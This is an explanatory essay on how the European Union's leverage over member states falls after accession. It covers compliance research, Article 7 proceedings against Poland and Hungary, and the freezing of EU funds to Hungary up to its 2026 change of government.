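# Suspension, expulsion and loss of leverage after admission to international clubs

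## Why leverage falls when a state is admitted

Many international organisations set conditions for entry, some stricter than others. To join the European Union (EU), for instance, a government must show that it runs a democracy with working courts and that it can apply the EU's large body of law. Members can refuse to admit an applicant, but once it has joined, they need some other way of holding it to its promises. This problem has come up again for the coalitions that governments are now forming around chips for artificial intelligence. Political scientists have studied how members' leverage changes after admission most closely in the EU, which admitted ten states in 2004, eight of them formerly communist, and then Bulgaria and Romania in 2007.

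### Terms

Leverage is the ability to change what a state does by giving or withholding something it values. The EU had leverage over Serbia in 2011 because Serbia wanted to become a member: told that its path was blocked without a dialogue with Kosovo, the Serbian government entered one. Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient meeting stated conditions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, give the example of Croatia, which cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia after the EU tied the opening of membership talks to the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. (The tribunal acquitted him on appeal in 2012.)

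Accession is a state's formal entry. A suspended state remains a member but temporarily loses some or all of its membership rights, as when the African Union barred Niger from its activities after the coup of July 2023. Expulsion is when the other members end a state's membership, as when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022. Withdrawal is when a state chooses to leave, as the United Kingdom did when it left the EU in 2020. An outside option is what a state can still get elsewhere if the club cuts it off. The Western Balkan countries have a poor one, since in 2016 the EU accounted for almost 75% of their trade, China for 5.5% and Russia for 4.7%.

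### What changes at entry

Bargaining power belongs to whichever side needs the agreement less or has the better alternative. Before accession, that side is usually the club. The Western Balkans supply about 1% of the EU's imports, so the EU can wait for an agreement but they cannot. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* compared how three European organisations pressed Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania over laws on ethnic minorities in the 1990s, and found that persuasion alone was not very effective and that the prospect of membership was crucial.

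At accession the club grants its biggest reward, which it cannot offer again. The new member can take part in the club's decisions from the first day, but some of the reward arrives later. Bakó, in *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality*, points out that the real financial windfall comes only after entry. Such money is a revocable benefit, which the provider can stop without ending membership.

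A new member gains votes and, wherever a decision needs everyone's agreement, a veto. Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 with an unresolved conflict with Turkey. By 2017, about half the chapters of Turkey's membership negotiations were frozen, mostly because of vetoes from Cyprus and France. A member can use the same power to protect itself or an ally from punishment.

Removal also hurts the members who stay. Their firms trade with the country, their citizens live there, and common projects would lose its contributions. Expelling a member therefore disrupts arrangements that people already rely on, which refusing an applicant does not. Leverage starts to fall even before entry. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that as negotiations advance and the EU invests in preparing a candidate, its promise to admit the country becomes more believable and its threat to refuse becomes less so.

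### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a government weighs the cost of keeping a rule against the penalty it can expect for breaking it. It complies when

c < p × s × L

Here c is the cost of complying, p the chance that others detect a breach, s the chance that a penalty follows detection, and L the loss from the penalty, net of the outside option. The numbers below are invented to show how these variables interact. In each row, c is 10.

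| Threat | p | s | L | p × s × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing entry to an applicant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80 | 57.6 | complies |
| Expelling a member | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 3.2 | breaches |
| Withholding an instalment of money | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 | 11.2 | complies |

A member would lose four times as much from expulsion as from a lost instalment, but expulsion deters less because hardly anyone expects it to happen. Expulsion would start to deter a breach if s were about 0.16, or roughly one chance in six. The threat of losing the instalment is just enough to deter a breach. If another lender replaced a quarter of the loss, L would fall to 15 and the expected penalty to 8.4, and the state would breach.

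*A model of Europeanisation with and without convergence* similarly argues that states diverge from EU rules when the domestic political benefits outweigh the sanctions, and that tolerance of breaches matters as much as the severity of punishment.

The inequality simplifies by assuming that governments are indifferent to risk and that s and L are independent. They probably are not independent, because a heavier penalty tends to do more damage to the states imposing it, which makes them less likely to impose it. The term c is a loss to the people in office and may have little to do with the interests of the country.

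### The external incentives model

The standard academic account is the external incentives model. In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier drew on case studies across many policy areas and candidate countries. They found that the model explained the adoption of EU rules better than its rivals, which held that governments adopt rules because the EU persuades them or to solve their own problems.

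In the external incentives model, the EU offers a government a reward for meeting a condition, and the government accepts if the reward is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Four factors determine how well this works. Rewards are more effective when they are large, tangible and close in time. Conditions are more effective when they are clear and the EU treats them as indispensable. The offer must also be credible, meaning the government believes that it will get the reward if it complies and will not get it otherwise. The fourth factor is the domestic cost of complying, which includes lost votes, broken coalitions and resistance from groups able to block reform. Credibility corresponds roughly to s in the inequality above, and domestic costs to c.

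After a state joins, the EU can influence it mostly through penalties, nearly all of them smaller than the old threat of exclusion. The penalties also differ by subject. If a member breaks the rules of the single market, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The main instrument against a member that damages its own democracy is Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the suspension of rights only after all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The model therefore predicts some decline in every area after entry, with a larger decline in democracy.

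### Market rules after 2004

In *After conditionality*, however, Sedelmeier (2008) found that in the first four years after accession, virtually all the new EU members had better records of complying with market rules than virtually all the old ones.

A follow-up, *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (Sedelmeier 2009), covers 25 member states from January 2005 to December 2009. It counts how often the Commission, believing a government was breaking EU law, sent it a reasoned opinion (a formal demand to comply) or referred it to the Court. The totals range from 30 for Lithuania to 334 for Italy. The eight formerly communist newcomers average about 76 and the fifteen older members about 168. Poland had the most of the eight, with 136, but still fewer than Germany, Belgium or France.

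Sedelmeier tested two reasons why a slump in compliance might only have been delayed. First, the newcomers had adopted a great deal of EU law before entry, and undoing it would take effort, so non-compliance might appear only in directives (EU laws that each state must write into its own) with deadlines after accession. But such directives made up about 48% of infringements among both the eight newcomers and the fifteen older members. Second, a clause in the accession treaty let the Commission act against serious breaches of the single market until May 2007, so compliance might have slumped once the clause lapsed. The evidence here is a little less clear. From 2007 to 2009 the yearly number of reasoned opinions averaged 79% of its earlier level among the newcomers and 58% among the older members, so the newcomers improved more slowly, and Poland's count rose by 38%. Still, there was no general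 slump.

The newcomers complied well despite scoring poorly on general measures of administrative quality. In Sedelmeier's comparison of the conditions behind good records, weak administration was even associated with good compliance among them. He suggests that the general measures miss the specialised offices that candidates had built under pressure to transpose thousands of rules quickly, and which survived accession. Governments may also have learned from years of Commission progress reports to see compliance as the mark of a respectable member. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) develops both explanations. If he is right, conditionality continued to support compliance through these offices and attitudes after the incentive had gone.

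Greece, Spain and Portugal joined in the 1980s with administrations about as weak as those of the later eastern members, but without the same conditionality before entry. By their sixth year they had more than twice as many infringements as the older members, according to Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), *Larger and more law abiding?*. In the paper's regressions, which cover the first ten years of membership across four enlargements, conditionality is associated with fewer infringements, but the effect is statistically significant only in some specifications. Börzel and Sedelmeier also concede that their conditionality variable distinguishes the eastern enlargement as a whole, so it could reflect something else about those countries.

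The larger worry is detection. The Commission can only count breaches it knows of, and it depends heavily on complaints from citizens and firms, so a low count could mean good compliance or poor detection. *Capitalist diversity and compliance* (Ademmer 2018) summarises research up to 2018 as finding that the eastern members were good at writing EU law into national law but weaker at applying it. Börzel and Sedelmeier accept that there are serious problems with application but doubt that these are specific to the east. They cite a comparison of 24 directives in which the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members than in the old, except in social policy. This seems enough to reject the idea of a general collapse in compliance, but not to settle how well the rules work in practice.

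### Democracy and governance after 2004

Democracy and governance are a harder test than market law, where the Court can fine offenders. In *Why No Backsliding?*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010) followed both in 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007, using yearly ratings from the World Bank and from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights. They compared the pace of change before candidacy, during candidacy and after accession with the pace in countries that were never serious candidates.

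In the raw averages, progress stalled after accession. The World Bank's score for government effectiveness rose by 0.036 a year during candidacy and fell by 0.008 a year after accession. Control of corruption went from a gain of 0.021 to a loss of 0.020, and political stability from a gain of 0.048 to a loss of 0.045. But Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that, after adjusting for history, religion, earlier reforms and other starting conditions, the new members were still improving faster than the non-candidates in elections, government effectiveness and, less certainly, control of corruption. Their advantage in the rule of law was no longer statistically significant, and Levitz and Pop-Eleches called the overall pattern "coasting along".

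The paper's strongest result is also its most doubtful. Freedom House scores jumped after accession, but the paper notes that Freedom House upgraded almost every new member in the year the country joined, for no apparent reason other than joining. New members also outpaced the non-candidates, but this is a weak test because that group includes much of the former Soviet Union.

Part of their explanation is that leverage had fallen less than people assumed, because EU money kept coming and had conditions attached. Once they add EU aid per head to the regression, the new members' advantage in government effectiveness shrinks by about a third and loses statistical significance. The rest of their explanation is linkage, their term for the ties of trade, travel and work between east and west. Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more made faster progress against corruption. In a survey of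 1,200 Bulgarians in July 2008, people with more experience of the West, their own or their family's, were less satisfied with their government's efforts against corruption and crime. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so more demanding citizens may have been the ones who went abroad. In the same survey, 8% of respondents thought EU influence had declined since accession, while 54% thought it had grown.

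### What the early results could not foresee

These figures end in 2007 and Sedelmeier's in 2009. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 then concentrated power and undermined democratic competition. More years of infringement data would have given little warning, because the count measures compliance with EU legislation, which is a poor guide to whether an opposition can win an election. Hungary's total of 60 was the fifth lowest among the 25 members. Levitz and Pop-Eleches did measure democracy, but as an average across ten countries, which can easily hide a decline in one of them. They were also encouraged by Poland's 2007 election, when by one estimate about 80% of Polish voters in Britain opposed the governing coalition of the Kaczyński brothers. The brothers' party, Law and Justice, returned to power in 2015. Levitz and Pop-Eleches did warn that it was too early to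 judge the effects of the financial crisis.

The external incentives model works better here than it did on market rules. For a government whose hold on office depends on the practices the EU objects to, c is very large, and as long as every other member must agree to a penalty, s is close to zero. Romania's government, by contrast, largely gave way when the EU objected to how it was trying to impeach a president who was unpopular and unlikely to be re-elected anyway. A government can also ignore the EU's democratic principles while obeying market law, and so keep the benefits of membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier admit that the model cannot easily explain why the most serious cases arose in Hungary and Poland rather than in other new members facing the same weak sanctions.

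## Article 7: suspending the rights of a European Union member

Article 7 is the EU's main instrument against members that damage their own democracy. *Article 7 procedures*, a public guide from the Council of the EU, describes it as a last resort. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but it has never completed the first of the three steps, and neither country has lost any rights under Article 7.

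### The three steps

Two bodies with similar names take the decisions. The Council is made up of ministers from the member governments, and the European Council is made up of their presidents and prime ministers.

Under Article 7 of the European Union treaty, the Council can first find a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's founding values. These values, listed in Article 2, include democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose this finding. The Council must hear the accused government, and four-fifths of the Council's members must agree. The Council can also send the government recommendations, but a finding of risk brings no penalty.

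The second step is a finding that a serious and persistent breach exists. Only the Commission or one third of the states can propose it, so Parliament can call for this step but cannot start it. The European Council decides by unanimity minus one, meaning unanimity without the accused state. Under Article 354 of the EU's other main treaty, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2020), the accused state is not counted and abstentions do not block a finding. A government with doubts can therefore abstain and let the finding pass, but a single vote against stops it.

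Once a state is found in breach, the Council can vote by qualified majority to suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council. ECNL (2025), a legal centre for civil society groups, gives this majority as 72% of the other states, representing 65% of their population. The Council must consider how a suspension would affect people and firms. It can later ease or lift the suspension by the same majority. The suspended state still has to obey EU law.

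Parliament must consent to the first two steps, by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members (361 of 720). It has no say over the suspension itself. The thresholds below are for a union of 27 member states.

| Step | Who can propose it | Parliament's consent | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk | 9 states, Parliament or the Commission | required | 21 of 26 in the Council |
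| Serious and persistent breach | 9 states or the Commission | required | no votes against in the European Council |
| Suspension of rights | follows a finding of breach | not required | 19 of 26 in the Council, with 65% of their population |

The EU treaties contain no power to expel a member, which can leave only by its own decision. A member whose voting rights were suspended could therefore stay in the single market for as long as it liked, keeping any rights the Council had not suspended.

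### Austria and the warning stage

The EU wrote the power to suspend a member's rights into its treaties in 1997, when it was preparing to admit formerly communist states. The original procedure had no warning stage, only a finding of breach followed by suspension.

The first test came from Austria, a member since 1995. In February 2000 the far-right Freedom Party, then led by Jörg Haider, joined Austria's government. The new government had not yet done anything that could count as a serious and persistent breach, so the other fourteen governments acted outside the treaty. They cut bilateral political contacts, received Austrian ambassadors only at a technical level and refused to support Austrian candidates for international posts. Austria kept its seat and its votes in the EU.

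In September 2000 three experts, whom the fourteen governments had asked to report, found that Austria was respecting European values and that prolonging the measures would be counterproductive. The fourteen then lifted the measures while the Freedom Party was still in office. The experts also recommended a way for the EU to monitor and warn a member early. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, added the finding of clear risk to Article 7. Austria's case probably also made governments warier of punishing one another over an election result.

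### The cases against Poland and Hungary

The Commission first used the warning stage in December 2017, against Poland. The Law and Justice government had taken control of the Constitutional Tribunal and was bringing other courts under political influence. The Council held several hearings but never voted on whether there was a clear risk. Law and Justice lost its majority in the October 2023 election. In May 2024 the Commission withdrew its proposal, citing the new government's plan to restore the courts' independence, although much of that plan was not yet law.

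Parliament opened the case against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The majority was 69% if abstentions did not count as votes cast, but 65%, just short of the required two-thirds, if they did. Hungary sued over the treatment of abstentions, and the Court of Justice of the EU dismissed the challenge in *Hungary v Parliament* (2021). Szabo (2025), in *EU Tools to Enforce the Rule of Law are Struggling*, argues that the lawsuit delayed the procedure. The lawsuit can explain only a little of the delay, because the Council held hearings while it was pending and still took no decision in the years after the judgment.

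One of these hearings, on 27 May 2025, drew more attention than usual because some expected sanctions, but European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) reported no breakthrough. There had been nine hearings by November 2025. The European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025), a resolution adopted that month, noted that the Council had never attempted to determine whether a risk existed and had sent Hungary no recommendations.

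### Why the breach stage never came to a vote

Unanimity minus one excludes only the accused state from the vote, so Hungary and Poland could each vote on any decision about the other. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010, said as early as January 2016 that his country would never agree to sanctions against Poland. This mutual protection required little trust, because a government that let the other lose its vote would also have lost its own protector.

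Some lawyers proposed combining the two cases and excluding both governments from both votes. But Article 354 refers to "the Member State in question", in the singular, and the excluded governments would surely have gone to court. The change of government in Warsaw ended the arrangement, but by then Robert Fico had returned to power in Slovakia. *The EU vs Hungary* (Pőcze, 2026), a paper for the think tank CEPS, counts both Slovakia under Fico and Poland under Law and Justice among the supporters who shielded Orbán.

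A finding of breach would therefore almost certainly have failed, but no government had to veto one because neither the Commission nor nine member states ever proposed it. Pőcze thinks the omission was deliberate. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance to which Orbán's party belonged until 2021, protected him for a decade to stay dominant in the EU's institutions, above all in Parliament. Later, governments were unwilling to impose riskier sanctions. Szabo adds that states that had not been accused worried that others might one day use the procedure against them.

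There were also tactical reasons to hold back. Orbán presented each EU measure to Hungarian voters as an attack by Brussels, and a failed vote would have let him say that Europe had cleared him.

### Where Hungary's case stands

The case was still open in early December 2026, eight months after Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Magyar's government reported on its reforms to the Council on 26 May and 16 June. Wahl's chronology of the year, *Hungary* (2026), records that the Council did not decide to close the procedure at the June meeting. The Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026) lists another update on the ministers' agenda for 13 October.

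The remaining dispute is about how much reform is enough. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's core values. In November, seven Hungarian civil society organisations welcomed important steps in many areas but called them "far from comprehensive" in the HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*.

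In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported that a final decision was expected in early 2027. Parliament may take a position sooner. According to Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026), a news report of 4 December, it will vote on the procedure at its December session. The report relies on a statement from Orbán's party, which is now in opposition and wants the case closed immediately and unconditionally.

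If the EU does close the case, it will be hard to count this as a success for Article 7. In both countries the breakthrough came when voters replaced the government, and neither government had faced even a formal warning from the Council. (The EU had also frozen money for both, which was a separate procedure.)

### The Court's ruling on Article 2

Nine days after Hungary's election, the EU's Court of Justice opened another route. Case C-769/22 concerned a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender identities to minors in schools, the media and advertising. The Commission had sued, and Parliament and sixteen member states had intervened on its side (Lobina and Martínez, 2026).

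On 21 April 2026 the full Court ruled that the law violated EU rules on services and data protection and several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also found a separate breach of Article 2, which lists the EU's values. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Values of the European Union* (2026), this was the first such finding in an action against a member state. The Court had previously relied on more specific provisions. For example, according to the Swedish research agency SIEPS, it held in a 2018 case about Portuguese judges that Article 19, on effective courts, gave concrete form to Article 2.

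The advantage of a lawsuit over Article 7 is that governments do not vote. The Commission can decide on its own to sue, judges rule on the breach, and an ally of the accused government can only argue on its side. Sixteen supporting governments would have been too few even for the warning stage of Article 7, which needs 21.

If a state disobeys a ruling, the Commission can also return to the Court and ask for a financial penalty, as a lump sum or a recurring payment (Chopin and Leclerc 2023). This has already happened to Hungary on another subject. The Court ruled against its treatment of asylum seekers in December 2020 and, three and a half years later, in June 2024, fined it €200 million plus €1 million a day for failing to comply. Orbán's government still let the daily fines mount up.

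The Court cannot take away a government's vote, however, and it is slow. Almost five years passed between the Hungarian law and the judgment. The Court also set a strict test for a breach of Article 2, which must be "manifest and particularly serious".

Article 7 also covers areas that the treaties leave to national governments, as the European Parliament pointed out in its 2025 resolution, while actions before the Court concern obligations under the treaties. The 2021 law broke ordinary EU rules as well as Article 2. It is less clear what the Court could do about a government that redrew constituencies in its own favour without breaking any EU rule other than Article 2. Szabo, writing before the judgment, understood the hearings to mean that a breach of Article 2 alone could not support a case.

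Legal scholars have also criticised the reasoning. Verfassungsblog's *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026) calls the new standard significant but doctrinally thin, and Martín Rodríguez (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of European Values*, sees problems in how the Court constructed it. The criticism matters because the next government brought before the Court will contest what "manifest" means. No defiant government has yet tested the ruling, since Orbán had already lost the election when the Court issued it.

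### Voting rule or political will

The argument for replacing unanimity is that two governments that damage democracy at the same time can protect each other indefinitely, and every enlargement adds another possible protector. Parliament's proposals for treaty change, circulated by the Council of the EU (2023), would end unanimity in Article 7, set deadlines, and have the Court decide whether a breach has occurred.

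Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 26 other governments would independently support a penalty with a probability of 90%. All 26 would then agree about 6% of the time, while at least 21, enough under a four-fifths rule, would agree about 96% of the time. If the probability were 60%, roughly the share of the 26 that joined the Commission's case (sixteen states), even the four-fifths rule would produce a penalty only about 2% of the time. Real governments follow one another's lead, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a looser rule helps most when nearly all governments are already willing to act.

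Changing the rule would itself require unanimity, because every member would have to ratify the amendment, including any that expected to be accused. The treaties let leaders move some decisions to majority voting without a full amendment, but they exclude the voting rules of Article 7 from this shortcut. The reform effort of September 2026 concerned foreign policy, not Article 7. *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that eleven states asked the EU to explore majority voting in that area.

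The warning stage is the best evidence that political restraint matters more. A warning needs 21 votes out of 26, so Hungary and Slovakia could not have blocked one to Poland, and Poland and Slovakia could not have blocked one to Hungary. Yet the Council did not vote on warning Poland in more than six years, and it has not voted on warning Hungary in eight years.

Defenders of reform can reply, probably with some justification, that the unanimity rule may have made governments less willing to issue a warning, since a warning means little when everyone knows the next step will be vetoed. But a warning would have had few downsides for the other governments, and it would have put their judgment of Hungary on record. Their failure even to try suggests that majority voting on sanctions would have changed little while Orbán still had the EPP's protection. It might have mattered more after 2021,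 if a few more governments had been willing to join the sixteen.

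## Freezing European Union funds: Bulgaria, Poland and Hungary

The EU pays its poorer members large sums every year, and it can withhold this money without suspending their voting rights. An early case was Bulgaria, which joined with Romania in 2007 although both still had serious problems with corruption and their courts.

### Bulgaria and Romania after 2007

Bulgaria and Romania joined the European Union under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, through which the Commission set benchmarks for their courts and anti-corruption work and reported on their progress. A bad report carried no automatic penalty. In *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link*, a brief for a group of Balkan policy researchers, Marović and Barbullushi (2026) argue that the reports changed little by themselves. In Romania, they helped where politicians already wanted reform, for example by strengthening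 anti-corruption institutions. Bulgaria formally met benchmarks but kept failing to deal with high-level corruption.

In 2008 the Commission suspended EU funds to Bulgaria over fraud and mismanagement, and Bulgaria lost part of the money for good. Marović and Barbullushi count this as one of two occasions when the mechanism had real leverage. The other concerned the Schengen area, whose members do not check passports at the borders between them. A country can join only if all the EU governments already in the area agree, and some refused to agree without better reports from the Commission, although no law made membership depend on those reports. Bulgaria and Romania stopped checks at air and sea borders in March 2024 and at land borders in January 2025, eighteen years after joining the EU.

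Both penalties put pressure on governments, but neither ended high-level corruption in Bulgaria. The Schengen reward also had a credibility problem, because in December 2022 Austria blocked Bulgaria and Romania from joining over irregular migration, which court reforms could not have fixed.

### Three ways to withhold money

In 2020 and 2021 the EU adopted three sets of rules that tie money to the rule of law. Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the conditionality regulation, lets the Council suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. The Commission proposes a suspension and the Council approves it by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and one ally could therefore not block a penalty under the regulation, although they could under Article 7. Because the breach must put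 EU money at risk, rigged public contracts qualify, but a biased state broadcaster probably would not.

A majority is also easier to find against a small member such as Hungary than against a large one such as France, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches* points out. The paper warns that governments hostile to the rule of law could block even a majority vote if they came to power in enough large states.

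The recovery fund is money the EU borrowed after the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments receive it in instalments as they meet agreed milestones, much as the IMF pays out loans. For Hungary, 27 of these were "super milestones" on corruption, public contracts, the courts and auditing, and the Commission could pay nothing until Hungary had met them all. Hungary's share was €10.4 billion, or about 5.3% of its GDP, according to *Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice, 2026), a brief for the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank. Governments had to meet their milestones by 31 August 2026 or lose the money attached to them.

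The third set of rules covers cohesion funds, which pay for development in poorer regions. A country must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to receive them, and the Commission judges whether it does, without a vote by member governments.

| Route | Reason for withholding | Who decides | Hungarian money affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | Rule-of-law breaches that threaten the EU budget | Council, by qualified majority | €6.3 billion suspended in 2022 |
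| Recovery fund | Unmet milestones | Commission, after an opinion from national officials | €10.4 billion |
| Cohesion fund conditions | Breaches of the Charter | Commission | €10.2 billion released in 2023, with further sums still blocked |

### Hungary's money from 2022 to 2025

The EU used all three against Hungary. On 15 December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion, citing weak anti-corruption rules, conflicts of interest and irregularities in public contracts (Law Society Gazette, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026). It also barred new EU grants to the foundations that run many Hungarian universities, which cut them off from the student exchange programme Erasmus+ and the research programme Horizon Europe. The same day, it approved Hungary's recovery plan with the super milestones attached. The Commission separately withheld cohesion funds over judicial independence,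 academic freedom, asylum and the 2021 law on portrayals of homosexuality.

Orbán's government made partial concessions. It set up an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU money, and in 2023 it changed the rules for the country's courts. On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence and made about €10.2 billion available. One day earlier, as Wahl records, Hungary had adopted a law creating the Sovereignty Protection Office, with wide powers to investigate people suspected of serving foreign interests.

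The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, recommended that the judges annul the decision, though her opinion does not bind them. According to the Court's *Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposes that the Court of Justice annul the Commission's decision* (2026), she found that the Commission had released the money before some of the reforms were in force or being applied, without explaining why. She also found that it had not properly assessed the reforms affecting the supreme court and appointments to the constitutional court.

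Hungary conceded little after the release. In December 2024 it sent the Commission a new law on conflicts of interest on the foundations' boards, but the Commission found the law insufficient and kept the 2022 measures (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*). The civil liberties network Liberties (2026) classed Hungary as a "dismantler" of the rule of law for 2025, even though it thought the withheld funds gave the EU "tangible economic and political leverage".

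Some of the money expired while it was suspended. The EU cancels cohesion money that a country has not used by a deadline, and Maurice puts Hungary's losses at about €1 billion in each of 2024 and 2025. These losses account for nearly all of the difference between the €6.3 billion the Council suspended and the €4.2 billion it later released. Losing the money hurts a country, but expired money no longer gives its government a reason to change, because the EU cannot offer it again.

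### A member's veto as counter-leverage

Hungary had leverage too, because the EU needs unanimity to admit new members, set foreign policy and make some budget decisions. In December 2022, while EU governments were discussing the freeze, Hungary was blocking an aid package for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It lifted both vetoes in a deal under which the Council suspended €6.3 billion instead of the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed.

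The December 2023 release of funds came a day before a summit on whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks, but he left the room and let the other leaders agree to them. In *EU Advocate General* (2026), Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, notes this sequence and that the Parliament suspected a trade. The law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele called the release "clearly a political ploy" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Three Readings of One Decision*, 2026).

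The timing and the poor legal reasoning make a trade plausible. But Hungary had changed its laws on the courts that year, so the Commission did have a reform to reward. Ćapeta also found that the Parliament had not sufficiently supported its claim that the Commission had misused its powers.

If the Commission was buying Orbán's cooperation, it got little for the money. At the same summit he blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, and he gave way only in February 2024. Hungary then held up €6.6 billion in military support for two years, according to the Kyiv Post, and obstructed the next steps in Ukraine's membership talks for about as long. In 2026 it blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months, which Liboreiro (2026) describes as pushing the EU's internal norms to breaking point. Hungary let the loan through on 23 April, after Orbán had lost the election but before he left office.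 Once the Commission has released money it cannot easily take it back, and the government that received it can still veto the next decision.

### The change of government in 2026

Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026, on a turnout of 79%. This gave it more than the two-thirds majority needed to change Hungary's constitution. Magyar took office on 9 May, and on 29 May he and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, agreed on how Hungary could get €16.4 billion, nearly all of its frozen money. *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels* (Zsiros, 2026) breaks this down into €10 billion from the recovery fund and two cohesion payments of €4.2 billion and €2.2 billion. The €2.2 billion payment depended on reforms to academic freedom and conflict-of-interest rules, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic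 political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn*.

The deal was mostly a list of conditions with dates, which Magyar's government still had to meet, though he boasted that he had done in three weeks what Orbán could not do in three years. In July Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. That month parliament also passed a constitutional amendment that removed the president, whom Orbán's party had put in office, restored the constitutional court's full jurisdiction, and set an age limit that ended the terms of four of the court's judges. Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026) reported that parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, most of them on the courts and corruption.

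On 13 October the Council lifted the 2022 measures. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that this released €4.2 billion and ended the restrictions on the universities, which may be able to rejoin the exchange and research programmes in spring 2027.

Hungary asked for the whole €10 billion from the recovery fund on 30 September. In November the Commission found that it had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). Hungary had only partly met the remaining one, an interim report on how well its tax rules work. It has two months to respond before the Commission's final assessment, and it could lose a proportional share of the payment. Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026) quotes sources who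 expect the penalty to be "minimal".

Four days before the election, Maurice wrote that Hungary was highly unlikely to secure the whole sum. Hungary came so close partly because its plan became shorter, although the 27 super milestones remained. The original plan had 368 milestones and targets, almost three times as many as the final request. Council of the EU texts show that the Council approved one revision on 10 July, and that on 25 July Hungary asked to change another 36 measures, saying that circumstances had made them partly unachievable.

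Hungary also stopped blocking Ukraine's membership talks on 3 June, five days after the deal on funds, as Brussels Signal reported in *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine’s EU accession bid* (2026). Magyar had denied any link to the money and said he wanted guarantees for the Hungarian minority in Ukraine, on which he then reached an agreement with Kyiv. Both the money and the guarantees could have mattered, since a government seeking €16.4 billion had good reason to settle its other disputes quickly.

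### Did the money work?

The case for financial pressure is that Hungary responded when money was at stake and ignored most other pressure. Marović and Barbullushi conclude that EU leverage over Hungary worked only once it affected access to resources. But they concede that Orbán's reforms often did just enough to satisfy the EU while leaving him in political control of key institutions, and that the pressure came after he had entrenched himself.

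By April 2026 the EU was blocking about €18 billion, or roughly 9% of Hungary's yearly GDP if €10.4 billion is 5.3%. But this loss fell on the whole country, while independent courts and prosecutors would have threatened the people in power. Orbán gave way where he had relatively little to lose by complying. Elsewhere, in terms of the inequality c < p × s × L, the EU had made both the penalty and its likelihood quite high, but what he stood to lose by complying (c) was greater still.

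Magyar had much less to lose by meeting the EU's conditions, because his party had already promised to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, reform public contracts and make the courts more independent. The EU was therefore paying his government partly for things it meant to do anyway. The money probably affected the speed and detail of the reforms more than their direction. Parliament would probably not have amended so many laws in one summer without the 31 August deadline.

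The frozen funds could also have helped bring about the change of government. Magyar repeatedly pledged to "bring the EU funds home", according to Freund (2026), and Maurice writes that his campaign presented restoring the rule of law partly as a way to get the money and spend it on public services. This is decent evidence that Magyar thought talking about the frozen funds would win votes, but weak evidence that it did, because he put corruption at the centre of the same campaign and also promised growth and better pensions. Voters angry about corruption might have voted against Orbán even if the EU had paid Hungary in full.

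The freeze may also have influenced voters who never thought about it. It left Orbán with less to spend before the election, and voters may have blamed him for the results. But the dispute also gave him a chance to blame Brussels. Separating these effects would require surveys that followed the same voters over time, or a comparison of places that lost more EU money with places that lost less. The freeze probably helped Magyar somewhat, but the campaign evidence cannot show whether it decided the election.

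If financial pressure works mainly through elections, it is slow and depends on the government still being able to lose one. Orbán stayed in office for more than three years after the Council's decision. In a country where the opposition had no realistic chance of winning, the same freeze might have produced only partial concessions.

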